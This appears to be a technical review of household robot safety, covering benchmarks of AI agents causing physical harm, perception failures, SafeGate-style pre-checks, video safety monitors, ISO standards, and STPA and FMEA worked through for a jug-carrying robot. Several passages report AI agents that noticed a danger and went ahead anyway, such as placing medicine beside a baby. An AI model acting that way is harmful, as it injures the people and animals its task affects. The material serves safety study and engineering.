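| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% | 74.7% | 7.6% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 91.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% | 94.7% | 18.2% | 86.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% | 92.0% | 52.5% | 69.4% |
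| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 8.3% |

Poisoning scenes account for about 45% of harmful runs. In these, the robot puts a closed bottle of medicine or cleaner next to food or toys, or within reach of a baby or kitten. Nobody is hurt unless something else happens later, so this is a weaker kind of harm than a scald. In the other scenes, where the danger is usually more immediate, the three strongest models had much lower harm rates than they did overall. The simulator has no heat, fire or breakage, and the program checks only whether objects reach a dangerous arrangement.

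Qwen3-VL-235B caused little harm because it could hardly do anything. The same was true of the eight VLAs in the study, which almost never stayed still in response to a hazard. After further training on harmless demonstrations, π0.5's success rate on the safe tasks rose from 19.4% to 38.9%, and its harm rate on the hazardous tasks rose from 19.0% to 34.6%. The models' failures had been preventing harm, and this protection will disappear as robots improve.

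### Was it perception or judgement?

The agents wrote a short thought after choosing each set of actions, and Chang and colleagues used a language model to sort the 1,224 harmful runs by these thoughts:

| What the thoughts contained | Share of harmful runs |
|---|---|
| No mention of the victim, or of the hazard as a hazard | 48.7% |
| A correct mention, but no sign of seeing a danger | 26.2% |
| Awareness of a danger, but the agent went ahead | 16.3% |
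| A mistake about the victim or the hazard | 8.7% |

Only the last row is clearly a perception error. Its share is low partly because every hazard in the test was present from the start and visible to the main camera, which ruled out hidden objects and stale records. In a real kitchen, perception errors would probably cause a larger share of the harm.

The first row is ambiguous because an agent that never mentions the cat may have missed it, or may have detected it and not considered it relevant. The high scores on the direct question suggest that the models could often detect the hazard, but the question prompted them to look for one. The researchers also asked the question only about hazardous instructions, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%.

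When the prompt did not say that everything in the images was real, agents often called the baby a doll. This counts as a perception failure, but the "baby" was a computer model, so an agent may have recognised that the scene was simulated. A stronger reminder that people, babies and animals were living beings cut harm from 37.4% to 30.4%.

When the instruction replaced an object's name with a vague description such as "the brown shape", mistakes about the victim or hazard made up 13.6% of harmful runs, compared with 4.4% with the original wording.

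An agent can identify one danger and still cause harm by missing another. Claude Fable 5.2 identified a danger in 67.6% of its harmful runs. In one example, it planned to keep the robot's arm clear of a baby while placing medicine beside the baby.

### Recognising danger and contact in images

Tests that ask only for recognition show that perception is a serious weakness too. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) turned hospital injury reports into written scenarios and generated videos. In September 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury in 92.3% of the written scenarios on average. Accuracy on the videos was lower by 40 percentage points for GPT-5, 27 points for Claude Opus 4.1, and a smaller amount for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

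The written scenarios already describe the scene correctly, so the gap is roughly what one would expect if the models had learned about injuries but were worse at recognising them as they developed. But the written and video sets contained different scenarios, so some of the gap may come from harder cases in the video set.

The models also had to point to objects that a robot could handle within stated limits, such as a maximum weight. They pointed to at least one forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of the images, depending on the model. Newer models may do better on all these tests.

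In *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (May 2026), Wang, Xu and Huang tested whether VLMs can detect when a robot's body is touching something. They simulated a four-legged robot sharing rooms with a person. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 had to use three moments from each clip to classify the robot as moving safely, hitting its surroundings or hitting the person. The models also had to warn of a collision up to about a second ahead.

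The best F1 score on either task, averaged over the three classes, was 56%. Random guessing would give about 33%, and a human expert reached 74%. Averaged over models and camera settings, the models recognised only 21% of collisions with the surroundings and 39% of collisions with the person. The low rate for collisions with the surroundings is especially worrying for a robot that handles glass near shelves.

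Giving the models extra information had mixed results. Adding depth images to colour images barely changed GPT-5.5's score for recognising current contact (50.9% to 51.4%). An overhead map of the room cut Gemini Robotics-ER's false alarms on near misses from 34% to 6%, but also lowered its score for recognising current contact to 24.2%, which is worse than guessing.

Part of the difficulty comes from the images. No camera showed the robot's whole body, and a light touch may leave no visible trace. The human expert also did badly on collisions with the surroundings. A contact sensor would avoid this problem.

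These two studies and LBJ-Bench include no real robot accidents, so they can't show how often grounding errors injure people. Jindal and colleagues say accident data on physical AI is scarce, which is why they started from injuries that people had suffered in other ways.

### A safety check that reads the same object list

SafeGate, the system that Obi and colleagues presented in April 2026, checks an instruction before the robot acts on it:

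1. A language model receives the instruction, a description of the scene, a profile of the user and a list of the robot's abilities. It lists possible hazards and any missing information.
2. The system matches each hazard to a template that people have written, with conditions for preventing it.
3. Fixed rules reject the task if a severe hazard can't be prevented. They refer it to a person if a hazard has no template or a critical fact is missing. Otherwise they authorise it.
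4. For authorised tasks, the templates become conditions that a program checks against the plan and again during execution. If one fails, the robot halts.

With GPT-4o as its language model, SafeGate authorised none of 100 unsafe tasks and 77 of 83 safe ones. GPT-4o with a simple prompt also authorised no unsafe tasks, but only 43 of the safe ones. The researchers wrote the benchmark themselves. With only 100 unsafe tasks, the true rate of approving unsafe tasks could still be as high as about 4%. SafeGate referred only 28.3% of the ambiguous tasks to a person.

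The gate relies on the description it receives. If the jug's contents are listed as unknown, the gate can treat that as a critical gap and ask about them. If they are listed as "empty", nothing in the description indicates a scald risk, and the conditions the gate writes for the plan will also assume the jug is empty. Checks during execution can catch the error only if they use new observations.

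Suppose the list wrongly shows the jug as empty in 20 of 1,000 tasks (these numbers are also invented). A gate that uses the list will approve all 20, and so will a second gate that uses the same list. A separate weight check that misses 5% of full jugs will let only one through.

In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) similarly point out that a robot's planner, monitor and controller can each work as designed and still rely on the same stale scene. They also cite 30 trials of a safety system for a four-legged robot, in which the remaining failures came from misreading the situation or misplacing a boundary, and none came from the robot violating a correct boundary.

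They propose corrupting an estimate that several components share and checking whether the robot still ends in a safe state. A tester could fill the jug with cold coloured water, set its record to "empty" and see whether the arm tilts it. Obi and colleagues report no test with a false scene description, so their results don't show how SafeGate would respond to one.

### Barriers that don't depend on the list

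Separate sensing works best when it measures something the camera doesn't. A second camera program may miss a clear glass jug for the same reason as the first, so the force sensor in the wrist is a better check. If the empty jug weighs 0.8 kilograms (an invented figure), a litre of water brings it to 1.8 kilograms. The robot can lift the jug a few centimetres without tilting it and compare the measured weight with the expected empty weight. The sensor can't measure temperature, so the robot should treat any water as hot. This check still depends partly on the binding, because the expected weight is for one particular jug.

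Force limits reduce the injury if the arm hits someone's hand. They don't protect anyone from the descaler or stop the arm from tilting a jug of hot water, which takes very little force. Wine glasses may also break at forces that are safe for a hand. Checking for collisions with the arm can miss hazards too. In an example from Tsai and colleagues, a robot moves a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm can drag the pitcher off the table without touching it.

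Stopping isn't always safe either. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, tilting the water by 22.3 degrees and spilling it. A controller that accounted for the liquid took 0.87 seconds and kept the tilt to 5.3 degrees. But a robot that wrongly lists a full jug as empty would choose the faster stop. The slower stop therefore seems better for every open container, unless the extra 0.14 seconds would let the arm hit someone.

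A VLM that watches the robot on video doesn't need the planner's object list, but it may be too slow to trigger a stop in time. In *HomeSafe-Bench*, Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested such monitors on 438 videos of household hazards. GPT-5.1 gave a well-timed warning in only 13.9% of the videos, warned too early in 37.9% and missed the hazard in 29.2%. Their own system, which uses a small model for quick screening and a larger one for doubtful cases, took 3.1 seconds on average. In that time, an arm moving at 25 centimetres per second (a speed chosen for illustration) would travel about 78 centimetres.

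The best time for a robot to stop is usually before its arm moves. In LBJ-Bench, agents made 88% of their safe refusals at the first decision, so an agent that misses the hazard at the start seldom refuses later. A household robot should therefore check for potential harm before starting a task, weigh the jug before tilting it, and rely on force limits and stops for any hazards those checks miss.

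### What the safety standards cover

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, is its first major revision since 2011 and states functional-safety requirements more explicitly, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025). Functional safety concerns whether a protective function, such as an emergency stop, works when needed. The Robot Report notes that the new edition also includes the requirements for robots that work alongside people, which used to be in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066. An industry announcement, *A3 Announces Revises Standard for Industrial Robot Safety*, lists new robot classes with their own functional-safety requirements and test methods, as well as cybersecurity requirements.

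According to Wang and colleagues, the safeguards in ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066 cover speed, force, distance from people, and protective and emergency stops. They work mainly through local sensors and limits on the controller. They don't check camera images for signs that a situation is becoming dangerous.

ISO 13482 fits the jug robot more closely. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots and addresses hazards to people and, where relevant, to domestic animals and property. The second edition, which replaces it, covers service robots for personal and commercial use, but not industrial or medical robots. According to the summary in ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, the requirements account for physical contact between people and robots, and the standard adds information on functional safety. The second edition was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026, but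 it may since have been published, as Intertek's webinar page *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300* refers to a 2026 edition.

ISO is also working on *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a standard for requirements that industrial and service robots share. It was still a working draft in April 2026.

The published summaries of ISO 10218 and ISO 13482 mention no required accuracy for recognising objects and no maximum age for a stored fact. A manufacturer would probably have to justify both in its own risk assessment. SafeGate doesn't fill this gap, because Obi and colleagues adapted its hazard categories from ISO 13482 and ISO 12100 without applying either standard in full. Passing SafeGate is therefore not evidence that a robot complies with either standard. A certified force limit restricts how hard the arm can press but doesn't ensure that it is holding the right jug.

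## Analysing the link between perception and planner with STPA

A robot can scald someone even when its camera, planner and arm all work as designed. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such cases, ideally before anyone builds the robot. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) treats safety as a control problem, in which accidents can come from unsafe commands or missing feedback between the parts of a system, as well as from parts that break.

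### The four steps

1. Define the losses and hazards. A loss is something the people involved want to prevent, such as an injury. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst surroundings. Tilting an open jug of hot water is a hazard. A person standing at the counter is not, because the designers can't control where people stand. Reversing each hazard gives a constraint, such as "the robot must not tilt an open container of hot liquid".
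2. Model the control structure. A diagram shows each controller, the commands it sends and the feedback it receives. Every controller has a control algorithm, which chooses the commands, and a process model, which holds what the controller believes about the thing it controls.
3. Identify the unsafe control actions. A command can lead to a hazard if the controller doesn't give it, gives it in the wrong situation, gives it too early, too late or out of order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long.
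4. Identify the loss scenarios. These explain why a controller might issue an unsafe command, and why a safe command might not take effect.

In step 3, analysts have to describe the real situation, not the controller's belief about it. "The planner commands placing while the jug holds hot water" is a correct description. "The planner commands placing because it wrongly believes the jug is empty" already includes a cause, which would hide other causes, such as the planner placing the jug despite having it listed as full.

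STPA is a worst-case method and assigns no probabilities. An unsafe control action stays on the list even if the robot has a safeguard against it, because the safeguard may not work when needed.

### How a wrong belief causes harm when nothing is broken

The jug robot's world state is its planner's process model, so a false or stale record is a process model flaw. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) illustrates such a flaw with a spacecraft. The lander's legs vibrate as they unfold, and the computer receives a touchdown signal. It switches off the thruster while the craft is still in the air, and the lander crashes. The computer followed its rules correctly, but its process model had the wrong position for the craft.

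Leveson and Thomas list four ways in which a process model can go wrong. All four can happen to the jug's record:

| Flaw | Jug example |
|---|---|
| The feedback is incorrect | The camera reports a jug of clear water as empty |
| The controller misinterprets or ignores correct feedback | The owner says the jug is full, and the system updates the record of another jug |
| The feedback arrives late or never | Someone fills the jug after the robot last looked |
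| The feedback doesn't exist | The robot has no way to sense temperature |

These causes need different fixes. Having the robot look more often helps if someone has filled the jug since its last look, but not if a jug of clear water looks empty to it every time.

A robot with an accurate process model can still have a faulty control algorithm. When an agent in Chang and colleagues' test recognised a danger but went ahead anyway, better perception would not have helped. Leveson and Thomas also warn about control algorithms that assume an earlier command succeeded, as SayCan's did after a failed grasp. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning robots, illustrates a remedy with a task record that distinguishes an attempted grasp from a confirmed one.

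A study of a real design gives some evidence that such flaws matter. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) analyses a two-armed robot that holds patients in position for breast X-rays. It traces many of the robot's hazards to mismatched timing, premature actions and misread system states rather than failed components. However, the study used STPA specifically to examine interactions with users, so it was likely to find hazards of this kind. The robot is still a prototype, and the analysis doesn't show how often each hazard would occur.

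### The jug robot's control loop

The owner gives the planner an instruction. The planner reads the world state and sends a skill command, such as "place jug_1 in cupboard_1", to the skill controller, which moves the arm. Cameras and a force sensor measure the resulting changes in the kitchen, and the perception module updates the world state, which the planner reads before its next command.

The world-state update is strictly feedback, but the perception module determines which facts to write and when, and the planner acts on them without direct observation of the kitchen. If analysts treat the update as a command, they have to check what happens when it is missing, wrong or late. Leveson and Thomas say that confusing commands with feedback usually makes little difference to the results, because step 4 examines faulty feedback anyway. Treating the update as a command mainly helps analysts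 find the problem earlier.

For this short analysis, the losses are an injury to a person (L-1) and damage to household goods (L-2). Three hazards can lead to either loss:

- H-1: The robot tilts an open container of hot liquid.
- H-2: The robot leaves a glass object without stable support.
- H-3: The arm moves into a space occupied by a person or a fragile object.

The table gives one unsafe control action of each type:

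| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The skill controller does not command a stop when someone's hand is in the arm's path | H-3 |
| Given in the wrong situation | The planner commands "place jug_1" while the jug holds hot water | H-1 |
| Too late | The perception module reports wine glasses on the shelf after the arm has started to slide the jug in | H-3 |
| Stopped too soon | The skill controller stops gripping the jug before its base rests on the shelf | H-2 |

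### From causes to requirements

The planner might place a jug of hot water because someone filled it after the robot last checked. Limiting the age of the record addresses this cause. The earlier invented example set the limit at 14 seconds, so that the robot could be 99.9% sure the jug was still empty. If the full jug also looks empty in a fresh image, the age limit doesn't help, and the robot needs to weigh the jug. If the jug is correctly recorded as full but the place step has no precondition about contents, the engineers need to add one.

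The late report about the shelf has other causes. The robot may check the shelf when it opens the cupboard and then spend half a minute fetching the jug. It may also try to check again but see only the jug in its gripper, because the camera is on its wrist. A limit on the age of the shelf's record would expose this design problem, since the robot couldn't meet the limit without moving the jug aside or using a second camera.

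All the limits in the following requirements are invented, apart from the 14 seconds, which follows from invented numbers:

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| The robot tilts a container only if it has measured the contents in the past 14 seconds | Delay the robot for 20 seconds after it weighs the jug, and check that it weighs it again |
| The robot tilts the jug only if its weight is within 50 grams of its empty weight | Pour 100 millilitres of cold water into the jug |
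| The arm enters the cupboard only if an image from the past 2 seconds shows a clear space | Put a plastic cup on the shelf 5 seconds before the arm is due to enter |
| The arm stops within 0.2 seconds of unexpected contact | Place a padded force gauge in its path |
| The gripper opens only when the shelf carries at least 90% of the jug's weight | Lower the shelf by 1 centimetre without updating the map |

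A cup that appears less than 2 seconds before the arm enters may not be in the image, so the robot also needs to stop on contact.

An engineer can check from the log of every run whether the robot kept to a maximum record age. Showing directly, with 95% confidence, that at least 99.9% of tilts are safe would take about 3,000 independent trials with no unsafe tilts. The age limit is easier to check, but it prevents harm only if its assumption that people fill the jug about every four hours is roughly right.

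### Amazon's analysis of a warehouse robot

*Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) applies STPA to a robot that carries goods around a warehouse at up to 2 metres per second. Gianpiero Negri, who heads the robotics safety centre at Amazon Robotics, presented the analysis at an MIT workshop in March 2026. The robot shares its workspace with people and detects them with a depth camera and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

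The analysis starts from three losses: injury or death, damage to the warehouse, and interrupted work. The three hazards are contact or near-contact with a person, excessive speed near a person, and a robot that enters a restricted zone or can't move. Negri derives nine unsafe control actions from these. Three involve stopping, two involve slowing down, one involves moving again, one involves changing route, and two involve updating the world state. The presentation gives nine selected causal scenarios and eight safety requirements.

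Three of the unsafe control actions closely resemble the jug robot's problems:

| Unsafe control action | Situation | Causes listed | Requirements listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late world-state update | The robot's estimate of its own position is off by more than 0.2 metres | Someone moved a stack of pallets; the motion sensor drifted | Position error below 0.2 metres in 99% of measurements |
| Confident but wrong world-state update | The sensor data differ from the training data | Workers in yellow vests; a weakening lidar signal; changed lighting | Detection of at least 98% of hazards in 50,000 scenarios; continued detection of people if one sensor fails |
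| No command to change route | The map is stale and the path enters a restricted zone | An emergency stop lost to radio interference | None specific to the map |

Every unsafe control action is also covered by a general requirement to show operators live safety figures and investigate any drop of more than 5% within 24 hours. This monitoring may eventually reveal a stale map, but it won't stop the robot from entering the restricted zone. A maximum map age, or a check for recent changes before each trip, would address the problem more directly.

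The requirement for hazard detection is testable but loose. A robot could miss 1,000 of the 50,000 scenarios and still pass, even if every miss involved a person in a yellow vest. A separate pass mark for each type of scenario would prevent this.

In several scenarios, no component fails. In one, a passing robot hides a person from the lidar for 67 milliseconds, or about two scans. At full speed, the robot travels 13 centimetres in that time. In another, adding robots to the fleet raises the processing delay from 22 to 180 milliseconds, so the robot travels about 36 centimetres before it can react, up from about 4.

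### The proposed Runtime Safety Supervisor

The existing robot's safety logic has two settings, normal operation and emergency stop, and human operators receive only periodic logs. Negri proposes adding a Runtime Safety Supervisor between the operator and the robot's navigation system. It has three parts:

- A monitor looks for unfamiliar inputs, declining accuracy, delays and failing sensors.
- A state predictor uses a virtual model to estimate risks a short time ahead.
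- A decision engine chooses a response in proportion to the risk, such as slowing down before stopping.

If the monitor detects unfamiliar inputs or a degraded sensor, the robot has to slow to 0.5 metres per second or less within 2 seconds. At full speed, it could travel up to 4 metres in that time, so the supervisor can't replace the ordinary stop command when a person is just ahead.

The supervisor also requires the robot to acknowledge each safety command within 10 milliseconds, and resends the command up to three times if it doesn't. Four attempts take about 40 milliseconds, which is within the 50-millisecond delivery limit. But if radio interference lasts longer than that, all four attempts may fail. The robot would then need to stop by itself after losing contact.

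The framework was still in development when it was presented. Negri had yet to schedule a 30-day pilot with ten robots, and a six-month trial with 120 robots was due to follow. The conclusion that the design satisfies all eight requirements therefore concerns its intended behaviour rather than results from robots.

### Do the tables agree?

One advantage of STPA is that a reader can trace each requirement back to a loss. Doing this for Negri's tables reveals several inconsistencies.

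The clearest example is the lost emergency stop, which the tables list as the only cause of the missing command to change route. Losing a stop command doesn't explain why the path planner failed to choose another path, and the tables list no cause for the stale map. In the handbook's terms, the lost stop is a safe command that never took effect. Requiring commands to be acknowledged would help with lost stops, but the tables link that requirement only to missing and late stop commands.

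Late or wrong world-state updates lead to contact with a person in one table but to the restricted-zone hazard in another. An engineer who used the second table to look up protections against hitting people would not find the requirements for accurate positioning or for detecting people after a sensor fails.

Other details also conflict:

- The stated limit is 40 robots per zone, but the overload scenario has 50 robots in a system designed for 20.
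- The decision engine has three levels of response in one place and four in another.
- The comparison credits the existing robot with stop commands within 100 milliseconds, although two scenarios describe delays of 116 and 180 milliseconds. The difference might depend on when the clock starts.

A program could catch mismatched hazard links and numbers, but it takes someone who understands the robot to recognise that a lost stop command doesn't explain a missing route change.

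### What a language planner adds

The warehouse robot has no language planner. Its path planner receives a mission in a fixed format, and its safety commands form a short list. A household robot's "place" command takes an object and a location, so 20 objects and 10 locations give 200 versions of the command. With four types of unsafe control action, this makes 800 entries. Analysts would have to group them by property, for example by treating all open containers of liquid together.

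A language planner also introduces errors in the binding between names and physical objects. The command "place jug_1" may be safe for the jug the owner meant but dangerous for the one the robot matched to that name. Each unsafe control action should therefore describe the physical object, such as "a jug that holds hot water". The owner is also a controller in the loop, and the planner can misinterpret an instruction even if its world state is accurate.

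Causes are harder to trace when the controller is a neural network. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts STPA to controllers trained by reinforcement learning, notes that the usual steps have to be reinterpreted for neural policies. A vision-language-action (VLA) model may have no readable process model to compare with the physical scene, so engineers may identify an unsafe movement without learning what in the model's representation of the scene caused it.

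Since nobody can list every instruction in advance, part of the analysis may have to happen while the robot is in use. Obi and colleagues' SafeGate does a small version of this for every instruction. Its language model checks each of the task, the surroundings and the user for four kinds of hazard: physical, psychological, operational and consequential. These 12 combinations serve as a checklist, but they don't replace a design-time analysis of the sensors and commands.

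### Effort, judgement and gaps

STPA takes time and expertise. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2016) compared it with two older methods, FMEA and fault tree analysis. In the experiment, 21 students analysed three systems, including a train door controller. They identified more distinct software safety requirements with STPA, but it took inexperienced analysts longer. With so few participants, all of them students, the result may not hold for professional safety engineers.

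The outcome also depends on who draws the control structure. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) notes that analysts with different perspectives may model the same system differently, which affects the rest of the analysis. If an analyst leaves the perception module out of the jug robot's diagram, they won't list a late world-state update among the unsafe control actions. The paper did not measure how often independent analysts agree.

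Leveson and Thomas describe the four types of unsafe control action as provably complete, but analysts can still miss hazards or situations. The jug analysis above covers all four types, yet none of its three hazards includes the earlier example of a robot handing a guest a jug of descaler. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal way to write causal scenarios, partly to help reviewers find gaps, but this can't reveal a hazard that analysts left out in step 1.

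### Language models as drafters

Language models can reduce the work of STPA, but they can also produce more output than anyone wants to review. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used GPT-4o to analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. The model listed 1,159 hazards for 145 losses in a few minutes for less than $2, then merged them into 50 with human supervision. Leveson and Thomas recommend at most about seven to ten system-level hazards, although Hong and colleagues deliberately included broader problems, such as poor personalisation.

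In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, an early study, Diemert and Weber (2023) asked ChatGPT 78 questions about unsafe control actions in a water heater. They found something useful in 64% of the answers and something wrong in 59%. The share of incorrect words rose from about 11% for the simplest version of the heater to 36% for the most complex. Current models are much better, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) report high accuracy for a later tool, which they tested on STPA models built by engineers and researchers.

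*Who Analyses the Analyser* (Tetteh, Shrestha et al., July 2026) presents a tool that divides the STPA analysis between a language model and ordinary code. The model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. For every command, the code then creates a slot for each type of unsafe control action, and the model has to fill the slot or explain why that type doesn't apply. The model therefore can't skip a type, but it can still leave out a whole controller or command.

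The size of the analysis varied greatly between models. Across an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone landing system, GPT-4o averaged 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 183. When the models analysed the tool itself, the totals were 48 and 248. At four slots per command, those totals imply 12 commands in GPT-4o's control structure and 62 in Claude Sonnet 4's. The longer list may cover more real problems, or it may divide the same system more finely. Tetteh and colleagues had no analysis by human experts to compare it with.

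They also tested 20 requests designed to provoke bad answers, such as invented safety standards. Adding 21 task-specific rules raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while general advice to be helpful, harmless and honest had almost no effect. The score measures how responsibly the model writes the analysis, not whether it finds the right hazards. The researchers describe the tool as an aid to expert review, not a replacement for it.

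Models appear to be worse at judging how serious a hazard is. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 hazard analyses from the car industry, all about cars that accelerate or apply torque unexpectedly, and set aside 1,000 to test nine models. The models were generally good at naming the people at risk, but the best F1 score for the required safety level, averaged over the levels, was only 0.261 out of 1. The paper describes the models as generally good at generating hazardous events, yet their best score for linking an event to its causes and surroundings was 0.200 out of 1, and they often left out important details of the situation.

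When asked to write out their reasoning, the models more often made the dangerous error of giving the lowest rating, which requires no special safety measures, to cases that engineers had rated higher. They did this in 41.0% of those cases, up from 14.9% without written reasoning. STPA doesn't use these ratings, but someone still has to decide which suggestions to pursue. For the jug robot, it seems sensible to let a model suggest unsafe control actions and causes, while an engineer draws the control structure and decides which suggestions to discard.

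## Analysing the same link with FMEA

STPA can show engineers how a wrong belief leads to a scald, but it assigns no probabilities, so it doesn't identify which fault to fix first. Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) is an older method that produces a ranked list of failure modes. The US military introduced it in 1949, and its basic steps have hardly changed since, according to *Analysis of Systemic Failures in Application of Failure Modes and Effects Analysis* (Perreault and Gallegos, 2026).

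### One row at a time

An FMEA is a table in which each row follows one possible failure. This is how engineers might fill in the row for the jug's contents (all ratings in the jug examples are invented):

| Column | What the engineers write | Jug example |
|---|---|---|
| Function | What this part of the system has to do | Report what the jug contains |
| Failure mode | How it could fail to do that | It reports a full jug as empty |
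| Cause | Why that could happen | Clear water in clear glass looks like empty glass |
| Effect | What follows for people or the rest of the system | The arm tilts the jug and scalds someone |
| Severity | How bad the effect is, from 1 to 10 | 9 |
| Occurrence | How often the cause arises, from 1 to 10 | 4 |
| Detection | How likely the failure is to escape notice, from 1 to 10 | 8 |
| Action | A change that would lower a rating | Weigh the jug before tilting it |

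The detection scale runs backwards, so 10 means that the existing checks would almost never catch the failure.

An FMEA row is easy to fill in badly. Perreault and Gallegos examined four rows from a medical device manufacturer, and one listed "System Shuts down" as the failure of a temperature monitor, even though the system was supposed to shut down when it overheated. They suggest defining a failure mode as a failure to meet a stated requirement. By that definition, a robot that refuses to tilt a full jug has not failed.

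The engineers also have to decide which part of the system a row describes. *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) notes that the same event can be a cause, a failure mode or an effect, depending on where one looks in the chain. For example, a false "empty" is a failure mode in the perception module's row and a cause in the planner's row.

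### Prompt words for perception

A working camera that still leads to a false "empty" is easier to overlook as a failure mode than a camera that stops working. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) proposes ten prompt words for finding such errors. The words are adapted from HAZOP, a method that chemical engineers developed to examine how the flow through a pipe could deviate from the design. They work equally well for filling in the failure mode column of an FMEA.

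| Question about each output | Prompt words | Jug example |
|---|---|---|
| Is it missing? | No or not, less, part of | The object list omits the jug |
| Is it invented? | More, as well as | A reflection appears on the list as a second jug |
| Is it wrong in value? | Other than, reverse | The list calls the vase a jug |
| Does it come at the wrong time? | Late, early, intermittent | The wine glasses reach the list after the arm has started to move |
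| Is it out of date? | None of the ten | The list still has the jug on the counter |

The last question is an addition, because Molloy and McDermid wrote mainly about cars. Cars sense the road many times a second, while a household robot may rely on a record from two hours ago.

"Intermittent" covers an object that comes and goes, or whose label keeps changing. Molloy and McDermid added it because of accidents such as the one in Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg. The car's software kept changing its classification of her, and each time it discarded the record of her movement. It identified her as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before the impact. A robot handling a jug could make a similar mistake if it deleted its record of the jug, including the weight, whenever the label switched between "jug" and "vase".

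### Four rows for the jug robot

These rows cover the four kinds of grounding error:

| Error | Function | Failure mode | Cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated object | List only objects that are there | Invented: a jug on a bare counter | A reflection in the steel toaster | The arm reaches out and hits someone's hand |
| Wrong object | Match "the water jug" to the right jug | Wrong in value: a jug of descaler | The two jugs look alike | A guest drinks descaler |
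| Affordance | Report what the jug contains | Wrong in value: "empty" for a full jug | Clear water in clear glass | Hot water scalds someone |
| Stale world state | Report what is on the shelf | Out of date: "clear" | Someone added wine glasses after the last look | The jug breaks the glasses |

FMEA traditionally ranks the rows by multiplying the three ratings into a risk priority number from 1 to 1,000. The scald gets 9 × 4 × 8 = 288. Weighing the jug is an independent check that lowers the detection rating to 3 and the risk priority number to 9 × 4 × 3 = 108.

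| Error | Severity × occurrence × detection | Action | After the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated object | 6 × 4 × 5 = 120 | Confirm the jug from another angle | 6 × 4 × 3 = 72 |
| Wrong object | 10 × 2 × 9 = 180 | Show the owner the jug before handing it over | 10 × 2 × 3 = 60 |
| Affordance | 9 × 4 × 8 = 288 | Weigh the jug before tilting it | 9 × 4 × 3 = 108 |
| Stale world state | 5 × 6 × 7 = 210 | Look at the shelf just before the jug goes in | 5 × 2 × 7 = 70 |

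Three of the actions improve detection. Looking at the shelf again lowers occurrence, because the record has less time to go out of date. None of these actions changes the severity, since hot water scalds just as badly after a weight check. To remove that effect, the designers would have to change the task, for example by choosing a shelf with enough clearance for the jug to go in upright.

"Detection" can also mean two things. In the rows that Perreault and Gallegos examined, it refers to tests before the product is released, whereas the robot weighs the jug during use, in the owner's kitchen. The revised FMEA standard from SAE International (2021) has a supplement for monitoring during use, with its own rating criteria. Engineers should distinguish between the two, because a laboratory test before release can't stop the arm during use.

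### Why multiplying the ratings can mislead

The table ranks broken wine glasses (210) above a poisoned guest (180) before any corrective action. FMEA multiplies the severity, occurrence and detection ratings with equal weight, so a mild failure that is common and hard to detect can outrank a deadly one.

The ratings are also ranks, not quantities. Suppose an occurrence rating of 4 means once in 10,000 tasks and an 8 means once in 50 (invented values). Going from 4 to 8 doubles the product, but the failure becomes 200 times as common. The product also understates the benefit of the weight check. If the check misses 5% of full jugs, as in an earlier invented example, it prevents 95% of the scalds, but the product falls by only 62.5%.

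Manufacturers have known about this for a long time. An older rule required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its product, according to Quality Digest (2020). The manual from AIAG (2008), an American car industry group, already advised against using the product as the main measure of risk. In 2019, AIAG and its German counterpart published a joint handbook that replaced it with an "action priority", as VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) describes. Engineers look up the three ratings in a table that gives the most weight to severity and the least to detection. The part for severities of 9 and 10 looks like this in Barsalou's version:

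| Occurrence | Detection 1 | Detection 2–4 | Detection 5–6 | Detection 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–10 | High | High | High | High |
| 4–5 | Medium | High | High | High |
| 2–3 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

"High" means that the team must either act or justify in writing why the current measures are enough. The scald is High both before and after the weight check, although its product drops from 288 to 108. To reach Low with the same check, the engineers would have to reduce the occurrence rating to 3 or less. The descaler starts at High and the wine glasses at Medium, which reverses their order by product.

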